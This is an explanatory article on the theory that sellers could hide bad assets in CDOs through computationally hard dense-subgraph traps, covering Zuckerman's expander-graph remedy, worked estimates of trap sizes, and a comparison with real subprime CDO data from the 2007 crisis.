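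He calls a set of products *pseudorandom* if the total value of a tranche across all the products hardly depends on where the lemons are. For any two placements of the same number of lemons, the totals must differ by no more than a small fraction of the most the tranches could pay. This separates the cost of having lemons from the cost of dishonest placement. If every asset were a lemon, the buyer would lose a great deal, but the seller would gain nothing from rearranging them.

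### Unique neighbours

Let *C* be the number of products in which each class appears, which equals the number of assets in the class. For any set of classes, a *unique neighbour* is a product that holds exactly one class from the set. A graph is a *unique-neighbour expander* if every set of up to 2*n* classes has at least *C* − *s* unique neighbours for each class in the set, where *s* is much smaller than *C*. (Zuckerman writes *d* for *C* and Δ for *s*.)

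In such a graph, lemons cannot be packed together. The 2*n* lemon classes have 2*nC* edges in total. At least 2*n*(*C* − *s*) of them lead to products with a single lemon, so at most 2*ns* lead to products with two or more. A trap of *m* products with *d* lemons each uses *md* edges, so

*md* ≤ 2*ns*.

The average lemon class therefore appears in at most *s* of the trapped products.

Suppose there are 10 million classes and 10 million products, each pool holds 100 assets, and each class appears in 100 products. For sets of up to 1,000 classes, a random graph of this size almost certainly has *s* no larger than 15. If 1,000 classes are lemons, at most 15,000 of their 100,000 edges lead to products with more than one lemon. A seller who needs 60 lemons per pool can therefore trap at most 250 products. If he could choose the graph freely, he would have enough lemons for 1,666.

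Zuckerman's main theorem turns this into a bound on the buyer's loss. Let *t*ᵢ be the number of products with exactly *i* lemons under one placement, and *t*ᵢ′ the number under another. The total number of lemon edges is the same in both cases, so

Σ *i t*ᵢ = Σ *i t*ᵢ′ = 2*nC*.

Let *g* be the difference between the average payments of a good asset and a lemon. Replacing one good asset with a lemon lowers the value of all the tranches of a product together by exactly *g*, and no tranche gains from it, so each tranche loses between 0 and *g*. A product with *i* lemons has therefore lost *i v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ, the average loss per lemon, is between 0 and *g*. The difference in total value between the two placements is

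Σ *i*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ′)*v*ᵢ.

Most of this sum cancels, because under either placement nearly all the lemon edges lead to products with a single lemon. The numbers *i*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ′) add up to zero, so the positive ones and the negative ones have the same total size. The term for *i* = 1 belongs to only one of these two groups. The other group involves only products with two or more lemons, so its total size is at most 2*ns*. The same limit must then apply to both groups, and since no *v*ᵢ is larger than *g*, the difference in value is at most 2*nsg*. (The printed proof says that the absolute changes for *i* ≥ 2 add up to at most 2*ns*. They can add up to twice that, but the theorem still holds.)

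Without any condition on the graph, the seller could gain at most 2*nCg*, since this is how much all the lemons together reduce the value of the assets. The expander replaces *C* in this trivial bound with *s*:

| | Trivial bound | With the expander |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the total value of one tranche | 2*nCg* | 2*nsg* |
| As a share of the most it could pay (*w* per product) | 2*nCg*/(*Mw*) | 2*nsg*/(*Mw*) |
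| In the units of the earlier cost table | *n* | *ns*/*C* |
| Example with *n* = 500, *C* = 100, *s* = 15 | 500 | 75 |

Zuckerman also shows that the changes in all the CDO's tranches add up to at most 4*nsg*, however many tranches there are.

### Building a graph that comes with a proof

Most graphs are good expanders, so a random graph would almost certainly work, but it is hard to be sure about a particular one. A dense subgraph is easy to verify once someone has found it, but there seems to be no short proof that a given graph has none. Arora and colleagues relate this to the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, which says that for some problems a "yes" answer always has a short proof but a "no" answer does not. Certifying an arbitrary graph would apparently require examining an enormous number of sets of classes.

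A designer who chooses the graph can avoid this problem by using one with enough algebraic structure that a single proof covers every set. Zuckerman starts from a construction that Venkatesan Guruswami, Christopher Umans and Salil Vadhan derived from error-correcting codes. It guarantees that every small set of classes has at least *C* − *s*/2 neighbours per class, counting both unique and non-unique neighbours.

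This guarantees *C* − *s* unique neighbours per class. Each class has *C* edges, and reaching *C* − *s*/2 different products per class uses all but *s*/2 of them. Each leftover edge leads to a product the set has already reached, so it can stop at most one product from being a unique neighbour. That leaves at least *C* − *s*/2 − *s*/2 = *C* − *s* unique neighbours per class.

The construction puts every class in the same number of products, but some products hold more classes than others. Zuckerman corrects this by starting with slightly fewer edges per class. He then splits products that hold too many classes, adds empty products, and fills the gaps with arbitrary edges. None of these later steps can reduce the number of neighbours of any set.

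The final graph has

*s* = 4(2*C*)^*θ* · log_*C* *N* · log_*C* *M*,

where the designer can choose any *θ* between 0 and 1. The guarantee covers up to (*sM*/(16*C*³))^*θ* lemon classes. A small *θ* keeps *s* low but covers few lemons. As the market grows, the designer can make *s*/*C* tend to zero by letting *C* grow like a high enough power of log *N*.

The formula guarantees very little at moderate sizes. In the example with 10 million products, *s* is less than *C* only if *θ* is below about 0.135, and the guarantee then covers only one lemon class. A random graph of the same size almost certainly handles 1,000, but Zuckerman's graph has no chance of being unfair. If buyers would accept a tiny risk of a bad graph, a regulator could protect them much better at this size by drawing one graph with public coins and requiring every seller to use it.

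### Limits of the fixed graph

Zuckerman's theorem requires 2*nC* to be less than *M*, because the lemon classes cannot have more unique neighbours than there are products. A random pool must therefore contain less than one lemon on average. The example with a million classes averages 10 lemons per pool, and the sample sizes that Arora and colleagues use for CDO-squareds give about 2*N*^0.1, so the theorem applies to neither. It does apply to some portfolios that satisfy the densest subgraph assumption, such as one with the same sample sizes but *n* = *N*^0.6 and a correspondingly smaller trap. For denser graphs, Zuckerman suggests trying *randomness extractors*, a related kind of graph, but leaves this as an open problem.

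He also leaves out CDO-squareds, and his theorem does not apply to binary CDOs. The trap is most expensive for these two products. The proof could be adapted to binary CDOs, since it needs only a limit on the average loss per lemon. But in a binary CDO on 10,000 assets with *b* = 300, that loss can be as much as the payments on 10 assets, which is 20 times the value of *g* in the basic model, and the loss grows with √*D*.

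The model allows only two types of asset, while banks hold assets with many levels of risk. It also requires every class to appear in the same number of products, although some classes are much larger than others. If good assets are better only on average, and not at every level of payment, a weaker theorem replaces *g* with the full average payment of a good asset. This replacement makes the bound much larger when lemons are only slightly worse than good assets.

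*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Computing* in 2019. It mentions no bank or regulator that has used such a graph, and the later research it cites on complexity and finance deals with other problems.

The graph limits what the seller can gain by arranging a given set of lemons, but it doesn't restrict what he puts into the portfolio, so he can still fill the pools with more lemons than buyers expect. If the assets within a class differ in quality, he can also put the worst of them in particular products without changing any of the graph's edges.

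## Whether the trap works at the size of real pools

The theorems describe portfolios that grow without limit, so they do not show how big a portfolio must be before a trap in it is both harmful and hard to find. In the 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora and colleagues write that their constants are reasonable and that most of the effects are already significant "at magnitude of thousands". They do not say thousands of what and give no example at that size.

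In an appendix, "Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" argues that asymptotic analysis best brings out the computational issue. It acknowledges that economists work with fixed constants, which makes its parameters hard to compare with the ones banks use. Irwin had already asked at CITP for real sizes and running times. Part of his question can be answered without running a detection program, because the paper's formulas limit what a trap can do in a portfolio of a given size. The figures below are calculated from those formulas and do not appear in the paper.

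### Nine conditions

Arora and colleagues list nine conditions on the parameters, some of which matter only for particular products or for detection afterwards. The right-hand column below uses *b* = 3√*D* and *d* = 6√*D*, as in their proofs, and replaces "much larger" with "larger".

| Condition | Purpose | With *d* = 6√*D* |
|---|---|---|
| *MD* ≥ *N* | Every class appears in some product | *C* ≥ 1 |
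| *d* − *b* > 3√*D* | Trapped products almost always fail | 60 lemons in a pool of 100 |
| *d*/*D* ≫ *n*/*N* | Trapped pools hold far more lemons than random ones | *n*/*N* < 6/√*D* |
| *md* ≫ *n* | Random portfolios contain no cluster as dense as the trap | *m* > *n*/(6√*D*) |
| *MD*²/*N* ≫ (*md*²/*n*)² | Cycle counts and semidefinite programs miss the trap | *m* < *n*√(*M*/*N*)/36 |
| *d* < 2√(*D* log *M*) | The number of defaults does not expose the trap afterwards | *M* > 8,100 |
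| *M*√*D* ≫ *N* | Honest binary CDOs have a lemon cost below *n* | *N*/*M* < √*D* |
| *m* (binary) or *md* (tranched) ≫ *MD*/√*N* | The trap decides whether a CDO-squared fails | As stated |
| Lower log-density in the trap than in the portfolio | The algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues misses the trap | For *D* = 100, *m* > *M*^0.89 and *n* > *N*^0.89 |

The last row shows how much a constant can matter. As *D* grows, the factor of 6 in *d* = 6√*D* matters less and the exponents approach 0.5. But in a pool of 100, it makes *d* 60 instead of 10, which raises the exponents to 0.89.

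The condition *M*√*D* ≫ *N* comes with a minimum value for *b*, √(*D* log(*MD*/*N*)), but this minimum is too low. In the earlier example with a million classes and 100,000 products, it gives *b* = 263. The lemons would then cost the buyer about 700 even if the seller scattered them at random, more than the 500 a direct owner would lose. Multiplying the formula by √2 gives *b* = 372 and reduces the cost of randomly scattered lemons to about 23.

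### The sample portfolio with pools of 100

The sample sizes for CDO-squareds were *M* = *N*^0.8, *D* = *N*^0.3, *n* = *N*^0.8 and *m* = *N*^0.7. With 100 assets in each pool, there would be about 4.6 million asset classes and 215,000 products. With 1,000 assets in each pool, there would be 10 billion classes and 100 million products.

At the smaller size, the seller doesn't have enough lemons. He would need 60 for each of 46,000 trapped pools, or about 2.8 million, but his 431,000 lemon classes contain only 2 million assets. He has enough only when pools hold more than 729 assets, which implies 3.5 billion classes.

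A smaller trap does not solve the problem. Under the conditions in the table, the trap must contain more than 3,600 products to stand out from chance clusters and fewer than 1,300 to avoid detection by a cycle count. No size meets both conditions until pools reach 46,656 assets, at which point the portfolio has 3.7 × 10¹⁵ classes.

Honest pooling also causes more failures here than the trap does. A random pool of 100 contains about nine lemons, which raise its chance of failure from about 0.1 percent to 1.4 percent. This adds nearly 3,000 failures across the portfolio, while a trap of 1,300 products adds fewer than half as many.

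### The room for a trap

The seller can choose better proportions than these. For any portfolio, the largest trap that escapes a cycle count is

(√*D*/6)√(*M*/*N*)

times the smallest one that an unbounded buyer could recognize. When there are as many products as classes, this ratio is about 1.7 for pools of 100 and 17 for pools of 10,000. With fewer products than classes it is smaller. For pools of 100, it drops below one once there are more than about 2.8 classes per product.

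The loss from the largest trap is *mV*, where *V* is the fixed sum that each binary product pays. Substituting the upper limit on *m* gives

*mV* = *n*√(*N*/*M*)(1 − *b*/*D*)/72,

or roughly 0.013√(*N*/*M*) times *n*. With as many products as classes, the trap therefore costs the buyer about 1 percent of what the same lemons would have cost him if he had bought the assets directly.

To make the loss exceed *n*, the seller needs more than 5,000 classes per product. Because *N*/*M* must also be less than √*D*, each pool must hold about 27 million assets. Even that is too few, because at that size a margin of *b* = 3√*D* no longer protects an honest portfolio, and scattered lemons alone would cost 23*n*. With *b* = 4.5√*D* and *d* = 7.5√*D*, they would cost only about a fifth of *n*, but each pool would need about 160 million assets.

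The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example, where the trap had 158 products. With 700 lemons per pool, it can have at most three. The formula *n*√(*M*/*N*) gave the higher number because it leaves out the factor *D*/*d*². Three failures cost the buyer about 15, less than the lemon cost of about 20 that an honest portfolio already had in that example.

### Looser constants

All these limits depend on reading "much larger" as "larger". Nobody knows the true constants, and the densest subgraph assumption does not supply them.

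The constants can be worked out for cycle counting, at least. When *m* is at its limit, the trap adds only an eighth of a standard deviation to the number of 4-cycles. If the seller accepts an increase of a full standard deviation, he can trap 2.8 times as many products.

He can also use fewer lemons per pool. When lemons were scarce, his best number was about 4.1√*D*. When detection is the constraint, he should use about 3.35√*D*, because the evidence from cycles grows with *d*². For pools of 10,000 that is 335 lemons, and the product fails with a probability of about 64 percent.

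Together, these changes raise the coefficient from about 0.014 to 0.08. The loss can then exceed *n* with about 160 classes per product and pools of 26,000 assets. Honest pooling at that size would cost about 0.7*n*, so the trap still isn't much worse. In pools of 100 assets, with as many products as classes, the largest trap costs about 6 percent of *n*.

The portfolio must also be large enough to hide the trap from anyone who compares products in pairs. With *d* = 6√*D*, the excess of *d*²/(2*n*) shared classes stays within one standard deviation only if *n* is at least 18√*N*, regardless of pool size. If one class in 100 is a lemon, the portfolio needs about 13 million classes.

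Suppose a seller had that many classes, and as many products of 100 assets. Counting the places where a trap could be, as in the proof of Theorem 2, shows that a buyer with unlimited computing power could recognize any trap of more than about 4,100 products. A cycle count would reach one standard deviation at about 5,100 products. Unlimited computing power therefore helps the buyer only against traps between these two sizes. A trap of 5,100 products costs him about 1,800, while the lemons would have cost a direct owner 65,000.

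### Small traps in a CDO-squared

A trap can be worth planting even if it costs the buyer much less than *n*. The clearest case is a binary CDO-squared, because a small increase in the number of failed products can eliminate the whole payment.

If the seller pooled honestly, about 16,500 of the portfolio's 13 million products would fail, with a standard deviation of about 130 if failures are independent. A trap of 5,100 products moves that total by 40 standard deviations. An outer threshold halfway between the honest and trapped totals would separate them almost perfectly, and the buyer would lose half the value of the assets.

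The trap works only if both sides know the default rate very precisely. If the default rate of good assets were a quarter of a percentage point higher than expected, the honest portfolio would cross the outer threshold too. Arora and colleagues assume that the model is correct, but in pools of this size, an error far too small for most buyers to notice has the same effect as the trap.

### Buyers who do not look

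The limits on *m* assume that the buyer counts cycles. Rating agencies at the time relied on simple simulations. These may miss tampering even when the dense subgraph is easy to find, according to a footnote in the October 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*.

Against a buyer who only simulates, the seller can put every lemon into the trap. He then fills 2*nC*/*d* pools, and the buyer's loss on binary products is *n*(√*D* − 3)/6, which no longer depends on the number of classes or products. The table compares this loss with that of a buyer who counts cycles, using the stricter constants and as many products as classes.

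| Assets per pool | Lemons per trapped pool | Largest trap ÷ smallest | Loss if the buyer counts cycles | Loss if he only simulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.7 | 0.010*n* | 1.2*n* |
| 1,000 | 190 | 5.3 | 0.013*n* | 4.8*n* |
| 10,000 | 600 | 17 | 0.013*n* | 16*n* |

With tranched products, a buyer who relies only on simulation loses about *n*/2 to the same trap, whatever the size of the pools. Small pools also narrow the difference between the two designs. A trapped senior tranche on 10,000 assets loses about 3 percent of its promised payment, but one on 100 assets loses 43 percent, because 60 lemons are a much larger part of the smaller pool.

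CITP describes a CDO as a package of hundreds of mortgages, and its example has 1,000 products and 1,000 classes, which is the "magnitude of thousands". At that size, with 100 assets per pool, the trap works against a buyer who only simulates. Suppose 60 of the classes are lemons, which would cost a direct owner 30 out of 500. A buyer of binary products loses about 2 if the seller scatters the lemons. If the seller instead puts all 60 in each of 100 pools, the buyer loses 35, or 15 if the products are tranched.

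The public test at Healthy Algorithms also has 1,000 products and 1,000 classes, but its trap would do little harm. A trap of the kind in the proofs needs 134 lemons in each 500-asset pool, and the hidden products have only about 20 each. With *b* = 3√*D*, those lemons raise each hidden product's chance of failure from about 0.7 to 1.8 percent, so the 25 hidden products together would produce about a quarter of one extra failure on average.

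The trap in CITP's portfolio does real harm to a buyer who doesn't check for it, but the check is computationally easy. Two trapped products share about 62 classes, compared with about 10 for two ordinary ones. A computer can compare all the pairs, fewer than 500,000, in moments. The seller cannot avoid detection by spreading the trap over more lemon classes, because he would need more than 1,100 of them to keep the excess within one standard deviation, and the portfolio has only 1,000 classes.

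## How the model compares with real securitization

In the 2009 result, a seller offers thousands of products at once, the assets default independently, and the buyer examines every pool. Comparing this with a real market requires a record of which assets went into which CDOs. In *Collateral Damage* (2012), Cordell, Huang and Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia used Intex, a commercial database, to compile such a record for the CDOs at the center of the August 2007 panic. They identified 727 publicly traded CDOs, issued between 1999 and 2007 for a total of $641 billion, and estimated that $420 billion of this would be lost.

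These CDOs had one more layer than the basic model. Lenders first pooled mortgages into mortgage bonds with senior and junior tranches, and the CDOs then bought the bonds. "High-grade" CDOs generally held bonds rated A or above, while "mezzanine" CDOs held mainly bonds rated BBB. A mezzanine CDO was therefore a pool of tranches, which the 2009 result would call a CDO-squared. (The market used that name only for deals that consisted mainly of other CDOs, of which there were 48.)

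### Payoffs

The most expensive traps in the theory involve binary products, but most real CDOs had tranches. In an appendix to the 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora and colleagues defend the binary model by pointing to credit default swaps, contracts that insure against losses on a debt. The cost of such a contract is supposed to rise gradually with the losses, but in practice even a small loss can lead to a downgrade, lawsuits and a sudden fall in price.

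The tranches themselves support the binary model better, because losses that reached a thin tranche usually wiped it out. According to *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs* (Beltran, Cordell and Thomas, 2016), a typical BBB bond backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) covered losses between 4 and 8 percent of its pool. It paid in full if losses stayed below 4 percent and nothing if they passed 8 percent. The junior AAA tranches of the CDOs lost 80 percent of their value on average, and the median tranche lost everything.

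The model also leaves out the timing of defaults, which affects what each tranche receives. Arora and colleagues think this omission only strengthens their result, since more detail should make pricing harder.

### The number of products

Arora and colleagues write that sellers construct thousands of products, but the market that Cordell and colleagues describe produced only 727 in nine years. If the 17 largest dealers had issued all of them, they would have averaged about 43 each.

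A buyer can search a portfolio of 43 products exhaustively. There are about 9 trillion groups of products, and for each group the buyer can find the bonds that recur most often by counting. A computer cluster that checked a billion groups a second would finish in about two and a half hours. Banks' full portfolios were larger, because they also sold CDOs of corporate debt and the mortgage bonds themselves. But a buyer who suspected one dealer of rigging its mortgage CDOs would have faced a tractable problem.

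The pools were small too. The average CDO held 137 assets, and a trap like those in the proofs would need about 70 lemons in a pool that size.

### Overlapping pools

The same bonds appeared in many CDOs. Cordell and colleagues counted 5,496 subprime bonds rated BBB, which the 727 CDOs used a total of 36,901 times. On average, each bond appeared about seven times and each CDO contained about 51 of them. This was possible because a CDO could refer to a bond through a credit default swap without owning it. Such swaps made up $201 billion of the CDOs' assets and allowed $64 billion of BBB bonds to serve as $140 billion of CDO collateral.

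This market is therefore closer to the October 2009 version of the model, in which one asset can back several products, than to the later versions, in which each asset belongs to a single pool. It also nearly meets the assumption that the seller has to use all his assets, because about 90 percent of all new BBB subprime bonds went into CDOs from 2002 until the subprime market shut down. That figure describes the market as a whole, though, and an individual dealer could still choose which bonds to buy.

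Arora and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that real sellers do not pool assets at random. Sellers try to pool assets that are independent enough of one another, and the model represents the result with a random graph. If the 727 CDOs had drawn their BBB bonds at random, any two would have shared about half a bond on average. But CDOs had to buy the bonds that were for sale at the time, and lenders sold most subprime loans soon after making them.

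Suppose, for example, that the bonds and CDOs are split evenly across four years, and each CDO buys only bonds from its own year. Each year's 182 CDOs and 1,374 bonds have four times as many edges between them as random pooling would produce. The whole portfolio also has about four times as many 4-cycles, far more than chance could explain. A buyer who compared this portfolio with a random graph would find huge dense subgraphs, even though nobody had planted them.

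Anyone looking for a real trap would have to compare each CDO with others of the same date and type. Accidental clusters would help a dishonest seller hide deliberate ones and give him an excuse in court. Arora and colleagues had this kind of clustering in mind when they doubted that fines would work.

The pools also changed after the sale. Most of these CDOs had a manager who could replace assets, usually for up to five years, and only 68 were static. Beltran and colleagues add that dealers were still filling many CDOs after the issue date. A buyer who checked the whole network on the day of the sale would not have seen its final form. A seller could add bad bonds later. A safe graph like Zuckerman's would protect the buyer only if the manager were required to keep to it.

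### Correlated defaults

Arora and colleagues describe their treatment of correlation as "highly idealized". In the basic model, assets from different classes are independent. Theorem 9 in the 2012 version extends the results to the *Gaussian copula*, which banks and rating agencies widely used. The copula gives each asset a hidden score, drawn from a normal distribution, that determines the asset's payment. If the scores are correlated, the assets tend to do well or badly together.

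In Theorem 9, scores are positively correlated for assets in the same class and independent across classes. Payments can follow almost any distribution, as long as lemons pay less on average than good assets by at least a constant fraction. Under these conditions, the seller can still design products with the lemon costs listed earlier. The proof hardly changes because each pool takes at most one asset from each class, so the assets within a pool remain independent.

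The theorem therefore does not cover a national recession, which affects every class at once. Even a slight correlation of this kind makes clean products fail far more often. For example, if any two scores in a pool of 10,000 assets with *b* = 300 have a correlation of 1 percent, the default rate still averages 50 percent, but it varies with the state of the economy with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. That is 400 defaults, compared with 50 from independent chance. A clean product then fails about 35 percent of the time instead of 0.13 percent, and when one fails, nearly all the others do too.

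The seller could bring the failure rate of clean products back to 0.13 percent by raising the threshold from 5,150 defaults to about 6,185. But he would then need about 2,370 lemons in a product, rather than 300, to give it an even chance of failing. The number of extra 4-cycles grows with the fourth power of the number of lemons per trapped product, so each pair of trapped products would add about 3,900 times as many. To keep the total number of extra 4-cycles the same, he could trap only about one-sixtieth as many products.

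In a pool of *D* assets, independent chance typically changes the number of defaults by about √*D*, while a common factor changes it by an amount proportional to *D*. In a large pool, the common factor therefore has a much larger effect than a seller who controls only a small multiple of √*D* assets. In a pool of 137 assets with a correlation of 1 percent, the two sources of variation are similar, with a standard deviation of 5.5 defaults from the common factor and 5.9 from independent chance. At a correlation of 10 percent, the common factor's contribution rises to about 17.

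Arora and colleagues reply that investors can hedge against a systemwide factor, for example with an industry price index, and that each asset's remaining risk is independent. They say their results can be adapted to this case but do not give a proof. The ABX, a suitable index for subprime bonds, did not exist until January 2006. A hedge can offset the average effect of a recession on an investor's holdings, but it does not change what a CDO pays, which still depends on how many assets default.

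Defaults on subprime bonds were far from independent. Cordell and colleagues call the bonds highly correlated "by design". Rating agencies gave better ratings to bonds backed by mortgages from many parts of the country, so each bond was diversified but resembled the others. A CDO therefore gained little diversification by holding a hundred of them. Most of the loans behind a bond also dated from the same period. The agencies nevertheless began to give CDOs credit for buying from different issuers after 2002, when subprime bonds came to dominate CDO pools.

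### Modelling error

The main rival explanation for the mispricing is that buyers used the wrong model. Arora and colleagues cite the economists Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford, who showed in 2009 that modest errors in estimating the underlying risks can greatly change the price of a CDO.

The errors in the subprime market were large. In early 2007, analysts expected subprime mortgage pools to lose between 3 and 5 percent. That July, the rating agency Standard & Poor's projected losses as high as 11 to 14 percent, enough to make the typical BBB bond worthless. A mezzanine CDO held mostly such bonds, so its AAA tranches would fail too. According to Cordell and colleagues, subprime losses had to be only 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as expected to make a mezzanine CDO worthless. By contrast, the AAA tranches of the subprime bonds would have lost nothing until losses were five to eight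 times as high as expected.

In a 2005 study, the investment bank Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB bonds could be downgraded if house-price growth merely slowed to 5 percent by the end of that year.

Under this explanation, a trap could have added little to the losses in the worst years, because a trap works only if lemons are rare. The CDOs issued in 2007 lost 84 percent of their value, and tranches rated below AAA lost more than 90 percent on average across the whole market. A dealer's arrangement of the bad bonds could hardly have affected these tranches. It could have mattered more for CDOs issued between 1999 and 2003, which lost 20 to 29 percent.

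Differences in valuation between banks could also hide the cost of a trap. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research that found sophisticated investment banks could easily differ by 17 percent in valuing the same product. In the earlier example with 100,000 binary products, the trap reduced the value of the whole portfolio by only 0.16 percent, too little for a buyer to notice in the price.

Arora and colleagues call the usual explanation of the crisis "probably correct" and ask whether better models would prevent future problems. "Even if you have the right model it's not easy to price derivatives," Arora said in a Princeton press release, *Financial instruments could be spiked with unfindable risks* (Schultz 2009). The losses of 2007 and 2008 are therefore not evidence for their 2009 result.

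### What sellers knew

A seller can deliberately hide bad assets in derivatives only if he knows which assets are bad. Arora and colleagues cite mortgages granted without documentation as evidence that the lemon problem is real. Beltran and colleagues argue that the biggest CDO dealers were well placed to recognize bad loans because many had bought mortgage lenders and companies that collect borrowers' payments. From late 2005, these dealers could see borrowers missing their first payments.

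If the dealers used this knowledge, their CDOs should have done worse than those of dealers with no such businesses. Beltran and colleagues compared the losses on high-grade CDOs issued after June 2005:

| Dealer's involvement in the mortgage business | Loss on junior AAA tranches | Loss on senior AAA tranches |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93% | 67% |
| Partial | 88% | 65% |
| None | 70% | 63% |

The losses are in the expected order, but the differences are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank bought lenders in 2006, and Citigroup, Barclays and Bear Stearns did so in 2007. These banks may not have known how bad the loans were, since a bank that knew would have had little reason to buy the companies that made them.

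Cordell and colleagues tested whether dealers had knowingly sold bad CDOs or had believed in their products. If they had known, the worst-performing CDOs should have come from dealers that were betting against the mortgage market, notably Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank. If they had believed in their products, the worst should have come from dealers that kept large amounts of them. The evidence favored the second theory. After adjusting for the characteristics of each deal, the CDOs from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS performed worst, and all four banks lost heavily on CDOs. Citigroup alone wrote off $34.1 billion. However, Merrill Lynch also lost heavily, and its deals were no worse than average.

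This counts against widespread deliberate deception, but it does not test for traps. Cordell and colleagues measured the combined loss on all of a deal's tranches. A trap moves lemons from some of a dealer's CDOs to others without changing the total, so it would not affect the dealer's average. It would show up as a group of that dealer's deals sharing unusually many bad bonds.

The dealers' holdings conflict with the model in another way. In DeMarzo's theory, the seller keeps the junior tranche, but according to Beltran and colleagues, CDO issuers typically kept the most senior one. A trap shifts money from the senior tranches to the junior ones, so a dealer who planted one while holding the senior tranches would mainly have cheated himself, and he would have done better to spread the lemons evenly.

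A hedge fund that held the junior tranches had different incentives. *The Front Men of Wall Street*, a study of CDO managers, describes the "Magnetar trade", in which the hedge fund Magnetar bought the lowest tranches of several CDOs and used credit default swaps to bet against their higher tranches and the bonds in their pools. Magnetar also pressed the managers to buy risky bonds, which made its bets more likely to pay off. Some managers were unwilling to give up control over the choice of assets, and many worried about their reputations in their other business.

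Magnetar's method only required the bad bonds to be in the pool, so it did not depend on a computationally hard problem. US regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a short-seller help choose bad mortgages for Abacus, another CDO. This would not have required a hard problem either, because Abacus was based on 90 bonds, which any buyer could have studied one by one.

### What buyers checked

Buyers could have learned much about these CDOs without solving any hard problem. Cordell and colleagues traced bonds from one CDO to another by their identification numbers, and they stress that this information was public all along, though access was limited. The CDOs were unregistered securities, which only large institutions could buy and which had to disclose less than registered ones, and reading the data took expensive software. Arora and colleagues assume even more transparency, since their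 buyer sees every transaction. They point out that this strengthens their result, because a buyer who saw less would find a trap even harder to detect.

Intex could value a CDO from its underlying bonds, but according to Beltran and colleagues, most buyers relied on credit ratings or on standard copula models that did not value the bonds. While house prices were rising, few thought the extra work worthwhile. The insurer AIG described the CDOs it held as "multi-sector", although mortgage bonds made up 77 percent of the original collateral of the CDOs that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took over in AIG's rescue. Ten of the 727 CDOs came with no list of their assets, but investors still bought them, and those ten did significantly worse than the others.

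Arora and colleagues note that the rating agencies relied on simulations but didn't test how sensitive the results were to their assumptions or try to work out how much damage lemons could do. The simplest way for a seller to hide bad bonds was therefore to put them in a pool and get a good rating.

### Complex deals

If complexity helps sellers hide bad assets, more complex deals should have lost more. Cordell and colleagues found that CDOs with more assets lost significantly more, which they interpret as an effect of complexity. CDO-squareds also did worse, but the extra layer made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the type of collateral. The main problem with CDO-squareds was that they held other CDOs. Deals made up entirely of credit default swaps did slightly better than ordinary ones.

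The year of issue mattered much more. Other things being equal, CDOs issued in 2004 lost 13 percentage points more than those from 1999 and 2000, and those issued in 2007 lost 47 points more. Anna Katherine Barnett-Hart had reached a similar conclusion in her Harvard thesis, *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), using data on 735 CDOs. She mainly blamed low-quality collateral from 2006 and 2007, along with the banks that put the deals together and the failures of the rating agencies.

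These results neither support nor refute Arora and colleagues' complexity ranking. The ranking concerns how much a buyer can lose because he cannot detect a trap, and a regression on total losses does not separate those losses from losses due to the quality of the collateral.

### Small gaps in knowledge

After August 2007, trading in these CDOs almost stopped, and the few sales were at prices well below what the collateral seemed to be worth. Beltran and colleagues asked whether a lemon problem alone could explain this. In their model, each seller knows what his CDO is worth. Buyers know only its type, its seniority and whether it dates from before or after mid-2005, but they know exactly how values are distributed within each such group, so the sellers' information advantage is fairly small.

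Sellers need cash and will accept a fraction *x* of a security's true value. At a price of *p*, they therefore offer every security worth up to *p*/*x*. Buyers are willing to pay the average value of what is on offer, so in equilibrium

average value offered / highest value offered = *x*.

Suppose values are spread evenly between 60 and 130. If *x* = 0.8, the price is 80 and sellers sell every security worth up to 100. If *x* = 0.95, the price falls to about 63 and they sell only those worth up to 67. Sellers trade less when they are less desperate. If some securities are nearly worthless, even a large discount may not be enough to start trade.

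Beltran and colleagues applied this model to 4,865 tranches from 672 CDOs, using values that Cordell and colleagues had calculated for March 2011. They then worked out how large a discount sellers would have to accept before at least half of the market, by value, could trade. For senior AAA tranches, the smallest sufficient discounts were:

| | Issued by June 2005 | Issued later |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade CDOs | 32% | 54% |
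| Mezzanine CDOs | 16% | 68% |

For all lower tranches, the discount was at least 45 percent. Few owners would sell on such terms unless they were desperate, so the model can explain why the market closed. It probably exaggerates what sellers knew in 2007, since it assumes they knew the values from 2011, when most of the losses had already happened. But Beltran and colleagues point out that trade can collapse if buyers think it likely enough that sellers know more, even if they don't. Arora and colleagues make a similar argument about traps, which can drive honest sellers away even if nobody plants one.

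The freeze can be explained without the 2009 result. In the model of Beltran and colleagues, buyers are ignorant because they cannot look inside a CDO. In practice they could, but the analysis was expensive. After the economy improved, some large investors paid for it and bought CDOs, including some that the Federal Reserve sold in 2012. If the obstacle had been an intractable problem, paying for more analysis would not have removed it.

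Beltran and colleagues also consider why anyone bought these CDOs. Buyers may not have known what they were getting. But even a buyer who understood that a housing crisis would close the market could have found most of the CDOs attractive if he put the chance of such a crisis at 1 in 20, and few analysts in 2005 thought it was that high.

### Looking for a trap in old data

Arora and colleagues expected their theory to be hard to test because traps may stay hidden and firms' trades are not public. Cordell and colleagues' data make a test more practical. A researcher with access to Intex can reconstruct which bonds went into which pool for 717 of the 727 CDOs, and each dealer issued so few of these CDOs that an exhaustive search is feasible.

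Researchers could test each dealer separately by looking for groups of CDOs that shared unusually many bonds compared with other CDOs of the same type and date. They could then check whether the shared bonds did worse than similar bonds that the dealer had spread more widely. Older deals would be the most informative, because nearly all the BBB bonds in later ones failed.

Even a positive result would not prove that a dealer had planted a trap. Two managers may buy the same bonds because the bonds are cheap or pay high interest, and bonds that pay high interest tend to be riskier. A researcher would also need evidence, such as emails or internal loan reviews, that the dealer knew which bonds were bad when it chose the pools.

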